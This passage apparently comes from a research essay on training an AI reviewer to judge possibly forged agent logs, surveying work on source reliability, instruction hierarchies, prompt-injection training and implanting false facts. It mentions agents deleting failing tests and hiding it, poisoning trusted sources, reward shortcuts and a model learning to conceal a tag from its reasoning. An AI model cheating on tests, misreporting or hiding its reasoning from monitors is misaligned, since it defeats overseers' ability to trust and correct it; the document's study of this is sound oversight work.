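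The model answered more questions correctly about the aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how it learned. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters and grew with model size. The researchers also found it in other language models and in a network trained on images of digits.

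The effect depended on how well the tags predicted accuracy. The model ignored tags that did not predict it at all. When the tags were correct 95% of the time, the model relied on them too much, and absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. Someone could exploit this by slipping a few false documents into a source with a good record.

When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They can't explain this, and the result reversed when they merged the two stages. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable source.

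*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the main effect occurs because a model infers how reliable each source is by finding the hypothesis that best fits its earlier training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some evidence for a more mechanical explanation. In their model, a training step on a reliable definition tended to change the weights in the same direction as a step on the matching questions.

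They also tried to read from the model's internal activity which tag an alias's definition had carried, but couldn't with the standard word order. A model may therefore absorb a claim more or less strongly because of its source, yet keep no usable record of it. That is a good reason to keep suspended items out of training data, since nobody can find and withdraw them later.

The experiment has a more basic limit for log review, which is that the model trained on the definitions, while a reviewer only reads the excerpt in its prompt. When the researchers moved the definitions into the prompt, the model could use them to answer but did not show the learned difference between sources.

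### What the reward pays for

Reinforcement learning can train a model to handle material in its prompt. The model tries out answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Whether the model gets better at judging how far to trust a source depends on what earns the reward.

Guo and colleagues first measured how far a professor, a friend or a dog could sway a model, then ran a training experiment to see how a model might come to be swayed in this way. They trained a very small model from scratch on 800 artificial questions with four possible answers each. Some prompts included a hint from one of two sources. One source was right about 47.5% of the time, so its hint should add 1 to the log-odds of the answer it gave. The other was right 25% of the time, no better than guessing, so its hint should add nothing. By the end of the first phase, the model closely matched these figures.

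In the second phase, the researchers rewarded the model equally for choosing either source's hinted answer, whether or not the answer was right. A penalty limited how far the model could move from its earlier behavior. The useless source then gained substantial influence, though the better source still had more.

With a reward R and a penalty of weight β, adding R/β to the log-odds of the hinted answer maximizes the reward minus the penalty. Here R was 1 and β was 0.6, so the log-odds rise by 1.67, which multiplies the odds by 5.3. If the useless source hinted at an answer to which the model had given a 25% probability, that probability would rise to about 64%. The source's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula because the reward didn't depend on it.

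The researchers chose which point in training to analyze partly because their model's curves there resembled those of real language models. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that real models picked up the habit in this way, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that they did. But equal rewards were clearly enough to produce the habit in their small model. The second phase also shifted the model's answers to prompts with no hint, even though that phase included no such prompts.

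Rewarding a model for correct answers may not teach it to look at track records. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem, two other AI agents' answers to it, and those agents' answers from five earlier rounds. One agent was always right and the other always wrong. After training with a reward for correct final answers, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 86.5% of the mathematics problems when it could read the agents' reasoning.

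The researchers then swapped the agents' roles at test time, so that the one with the perfect record was wrong. Accuracy fell only to 81.1% in mathematics and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% in coding, whereas a model that relied on the record should have done much worse. The model had learned to judge the answers themselves and had mostly ignored the record. When both agents were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 48.7% in mathematics and 32.4% in coding.

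Their remedy splits the work into two steps. In the first step, the model sees only the history, writes a profile of each agent and names the most reliable one. In the second, it sees the profile and the new answers but not the raw history. The table gives Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy after training with different rewards:

| Training | Mathematics, answers only | Coding, answers only | Mathematics, with reasoning | Coding, with reasoning |
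|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, reward for the correct answer | 73.0% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| One step, extra reward for naming the reliable agent | 62.2% | 55.4% | 75.7% | 82.4% |
| Two steps, reward for the correct answer | 75.7% | 77.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Two steps, extra reward for naming the reliable agent | 81.1% | 89.2% | 100% | 100% |

The same extra reward helped in one design and hurt in the other. In the one-step version, the model identified the reliable agent from clues in the new answers and collected the reward without studying the history. Hiding the new answers removed that shortcut.

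This is the closest anyone seems to have come to training a reviewer to weigh its sources. But the gains were less consistent on harder questions with four agents, where the test sets had only 90 and 40 questions. Every case also included one strong agent, so a model only had to identify that agent, not work out how much weight to give a source that is right 70% of the time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that relying on track records is also risky, because a source that earned trust and then became unreliable could mislead the model badly.

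### Refusing a command and doubting a claim

There is much more research on training models to rank instructions by who gave them. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method, which ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool results. Each message narrows the set of acceptable responses in that order. If a lower-ranked message would leave no acceptable response, the model should ignore the part that conflicts with higher-ranked messages.

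The training tasks are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure nearly always means the model obeyed the wrong message. A short program grades each response. During training, a second model writes lower-ranked messages designed to make the first model break the rule, tests them on its current version and revises them. In other tasks, the model receives harmless requests that look forbidden and fails if it refuses.

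GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of this skill rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The improvement carried over to some kinds of conflict that weren't in the training set, but the score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The model also became slightly less pleasant to use, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

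Other researchers have varied the method:

- *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to get models to reason about which instruction takes priority. Another model rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt and left the rest compatible.
- *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels. Most of its examples without an attack in the external data still include harmless external data, so that a model doesn't learn to treat every document as an attack.
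- Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that OpenAI's and NVIDIA's training sets lacked cases in which two messages set competing goals. Adding such cases helped models on real-world tasks that were not in the training data.

A reviewer needs this skill to handle the last line of the log excerpt. The reviewer's job is to judge the agent, but that line introduces a different goal, which is to revoke the agent's access. After the training, the reviewer should be more likely to keep judging the agent.

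But the same rule gives bad results when a reviewer applies it to claims. The excerpt's claim that the agent deleted failing tests conflicts with the agent's report, and the excerpt arrived through the lowest-ranked channel. Dropping the claim for that reason would mean deciding it is false. A model can settle a conflict between commands by looking up their ranks, because authority depends on who is speaking. But a claim from a low-ranked source can be true, and a developer with the authority to give orders can be wrong about what happened at 13:50. While a model can obey or ignore a command, a doubtful claim should usually shift its estimate of what happened only partway.

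The two skills also need different training data. A program can check whether a response contains "kiwi" from the text alone, but grading a reviewer's doubt about a log requires a record of whether the log was genuine. Training a reviewer to rank instructions could also make it too dismissive of tool results or too ready to believe system messages. Researchers could check for this fairly easily by running the professor-and-dog test on a model before and after the training.

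### What false training data does to other beliefs

Any training program for reviewers will contain a lot of forged logs, so its designers need to know how training on false material affects a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

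Implanted facts often affected answers several steps removed from the original claim. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Warning the model that it had just trained on something false, and telling it to use common sense, weakened the beliefs only slightly. When the researchers put the false facts in the prompt instead of training the model on them, it often gave them up under pressure. Absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were fragile even after training.

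*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tracks how false beliefs spread in two smaller Llama models. It uses a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity how strongly the model represents a statement as true. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on documents claiming that mathematical results depend on location raised its score for that claim from 0.40 to 0.94. Scores for related claims rose by 0.16, and scores for their opposites fell by 0.26. For the other two false facts, related beliefs hardly changed in this model. They changed more in the 3-billion-parameter model, but so did unrelated beliefs.

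Training on false facts also narrowed the gap between the 8-billion-parameter model's scores for plainly true and plainly false statements, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel-booking dialogues left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems narrowed it to 0.75, so falsehood probably isn't the only cause. These figures are rough because there were only 20 to 40 statements of each kind.

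Training should reward a reviewer's estimates and never train it to predict the text of the logs, because these models absorbed the false facts by predicting text. The training cases should also use invented companies and agents, so that any belief the reviewer still picks up from them isn't about anything real.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They wanted one model that would treat any fact as true if it appeared inside a particular tag in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with the relevant fact placed in the tag before each document, and then tested it on new facts. On simple questions, the untrained model acted on a new fact without mentioning the tag 9% of the time. That rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000.

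They want the model to believe whatever the tag contains, which is the opposite of an overseer's aim. But the result suggests that training on enough varied cases can teach a model a general way to treat whatever information appears in a tag. A tag meaning "not yet assessed" might work the same way, though nobody seems to have tried it.

### A recipe for training a reviewer

The company starts with cases whose answers it knows. It can run coding agents in a sealed environment that records every step, and give some of them tasks that tempt them to cheat, as Ghosh did with impossible tests. The recordings then show which agents deleted failing tests and hid it. Software makes genuine logs by taking excerpts from the agent's own recording, and forged logs by taking incriminating excerpts from another run and changing the names and times to fit. If a separate program invented the forgeries, the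 reviewer could learn to recognize that program's style, much as Qwen found a shortcut in the one-step training.

The company should also build cases with proportions other than the running example's 95% and 5%, such as logs in which the deleted tests may have been obsolete. Otherwise the reviewer could memorize those two numbers.

Next, the software picks the source's reliability at random, perhaps 10%, 40%, 70% or 90%, and includes it in the prompt. It then makes that share of the source's incriminating logs genuine. If every source were equally reliable, the reviewer would not need to read the figure. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gives an example from agent memory, with no training. When every claim had the same reliability, a method that weighted claims by reliability scored 67.1, compared with 73.5 for a method that believed the latest claim. When the reliabilities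 varied and reflected how far each source deserved trust, the weighting method scored 100 and the latest-claim method 74.3.

Some prompts should describe the source in words or give its track record, because the small models in the hint experiments responded poorly to percentages. The confidence of the log's wording should not be a clue to its reliability. In the memory study, software inferred an average reliability of 0.95 for confident-sounding statements and 0.23 for hedged ones, but a forger can easily sound confident.

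Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, recommend that training in the use of evidence account for the receiving model, the evidence, and how the two depend on each other. They also warn that evidence from agents with a common cause should be discounted. The training set should therefore include pairs of logs from one sender, which are usually genuine or forged together, and pairs from unconnected senders. It should also include cases with a signed log and cases with no log, so that the reviewer doesn't learn to doubt everything or change how it handles ordinary work.

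The reviewer then gives three numbers for each case: the chance of misconduct if the log is genuine, the chance of misconduct if it is forged, and the chance that it is genuine. The two-step results suggest asking the reviewer to estimate the source's reliability from its record before reading the log, and rewarding that estimate separately. The reviewer can then revise the estimate after reading the log.

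Finally, the software reveals whether the log was genuine and whether the agent misbehaved. It scores the estimate for the branch that came true and the estimate of whether the log was genuine. The case gives no information about the other branch, so the software doesn't score that estimate.

### Scoring the branch that came true

Squared error works well as the penalty. It is the square of the difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the agent misbehaved and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the log is forged and the agent is innocent. A reviewer that gave 5% for the forged branch gets a penalty of 0.05², or 0.0025. A reviewer that gave the blended 41% in both branches gets 0.41², or 0.168. A reviewer that treated the log as genuine and gave 95% in both branches gets 0.95², or 0.90.

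A single case can mislead, because a forged log sometimes concerns a guilty agent, and then the estimate of 5% gets the penalty of 0.90. Over many cases from a source whose incriminating logs are genuine 40% of the time, the averages are:

| Estimate if genuine | Estimate if forged | Penalty when forged and innocent | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.048 |
| 41% | 41% | 0.168 | 0.242 |
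| 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.534 |

The blended 41% gets a high penalty because it estimates the overall chance of misconduct, but the question was how likely misconduct is *if the log is forged*.

A reviewer could avoid the branch penalty entirely without knowing how far to trust the source, so its estimate that the log is genuine needs a separate penalty. If 40% of the incriminating logs are genuine, an estimate of 40% gets a penalty of 0.16 when the log is forged and 0.36 when it is genuine, or 0.24 on average. An estimate of 92%, the genuine share of all the company's logs, would average 0.51.

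Squared error rewards honest estimates. If the true chance of something is p and the reviewer gives q, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The reviewer can't change the first part, and the second part is zero only when q equals p. This holds for each branch separately, provided the software chooses which branch to score by whether the log is actually genuine. If the software used the reviewer's estimate instead, the reviewer could steer the scoring toward the branch that is easier to predict. With reliabilities of 10%, 40%, 70% and 90%, slightly more than half of the logs are genuine, so the reviewer gets plenty of practice on each branch.

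Like squared error, the logarithmic rule rewards honesty, and it can also score debaters. But it gives an infinite penalty to a reviewer that puts the probability of misconduct at 0% and is wrong, so one mislabeled case could disrupt training. Squared error limits this risk because its penalty never exceeds 1.

### Hedging, missing answers and artificial doubt

A reviewer might learn that vague answers are safe. Squared error penalizes large hedges heavily. Answering 50% in the forged branch gives an average penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.048 for the correct 5%. Giving every source the same middling reliability adds about 0.09 to the average penalty in a training set with these four levels. But always answering 15% when the correct answer is 5% adds only 0.01, and training might never remove so small an error. The company can detect it by comparing average estimates with actual rates over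 a few hundred cases.

A reviewer can also hedge in the final decision by giving good estimates and then refusing to make a finding even when the log is signed. Training should therefore score the decision as well as the estimates in cases with signed logs. OpenAI's harmless-looking requests are a similar safeguard. On tasks like those in training, they raised GPT-5-Mini's score for avoiding needless refusals from 79% to 100%. On an outside test the score barely changed, from 91% to 90%, so such cases may do more to prevent new overcaution than to reduce existing overcaution.

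Many real cases are never resolved because the original log is gone, and unresolved cases can't be scored. Sealed environments avoid this problem, but a company will also want to train on its own past cases, and the resolved ones may not be typical. Investigators probably find crude forgeries easier to expose than skillful ones, so a reviewer trained only on resolved cases could learn to expect only crude forgeries.

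The company can partly correct for this by paying for thorough investigations of a random sample of real cases and giving those results extra weight, as with the spot checks on a cheap verifier. If an investigation establishes that a log is genuine but not why the agent deleted the tests, the software can score the reviewer's estimate of whether the log is genuine and skip its estimate of the agent's motive. The software shouldn't label unresolved logs "forged", because the reviewer would then learn that a claim without proof is false. The reviewer still won't learn anything from forgeries that no investigation can expose.

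Training exercises may also present doubt too neatly for the skill to transfer to real work, where senders don't come with a stated reliability of, say, 40%. Sutradhar and Roger tested their model mainly on new facts from the same generator as the training facts, and it did less well on false facts from two public collections. Their results improved steadily with the number of facts, which suggests using many varied cases. *IH-Challenge* is more encouraging about transfer, since training on artificial tasks improved the model's resistance to human attackers. But that training taught the model to ignore commands, which may transfer more easily than judging how much weight a claim deserves.

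Like OpenAI, the company could use an attacking model, which would rewrite the forged logs until they fool the current reviewer. The correct answers would stay fixed, because the recordings determine them before the attacker starts. The software would also have to keep the share of forged logs at the level stated in the prompts. The best test would use old, real cases whose original logs turned up later, as long as the company had kept all of them out of training.

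### Do the written branches affect the verdict?

A reviewer could write two neat branches and reach its verdict in some other way, and training could make this worse. Sutradhar and Roger added a second round of training that rewarded their model for acting on the fact in the tag without mentioning the tag in its answer or written reasoning. The model's measured belief rate went up, but the reward was for almost the same thing that the test measured, so the model might only have learned not to mention the tag. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their belief tests harder to trust.

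The recipe should therefore score only the three estimates, not the reasoning around them. If a grader rewarded branches for looking careful, the model would learn to make them look careful, and the company would lose a way to find out what went wrong.

A better check is to change something that should affect the verdict and see whether it does. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) gives a model two sources that support opposite answers, one with 7 correct reports out of 8 and the other with 4 out of 8, then swaps their records while leaving their current reports unchanged. A separate question tests whether the model can identify the source with the better record. This distinguishes a model that misread the records from one that read them correctly but didn't use them. If only two answers are possible and the model has no other information, a source that is right half the time provides no evidence.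 Taking the records at face value, the model should therefore be 87.5% confident in the first source's answer before the swap and 12.5% confident afterwards. A model that writes at length about reliability but whose confidence barely changes isn't using that reasoning in its verdict.

Researchers can also look inside the model, as Sutradhar and Roger did with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's activity partway through its calculations into words. When the original model dealt with a false fact from the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained model, they came up about as rarely as for true facts. The same tool could show whether such words come up while a reviewer works through the "genuine" branch, which might mean that the reviewer has already rejected the log. This is weaker evidence than the swap, because a model could represent doubt in ways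 that don't translate into those words. The company should also keep the tool's results out of the reward, or training may teach the reviewer to pass this test as well.

Software can make the overall estimate depend on the branches by calculating the chance of misconduct from the reviewer's three numbers, instead of asking the reviewer for a fourth. A reviewer that has already decided could still choose three numbers that produce the answer it wants. The penalties discourage this in training, where the truth always becomes known, but in real cases the company would still need to swap the source's record occasionally and check that the reviewer's numbers change.
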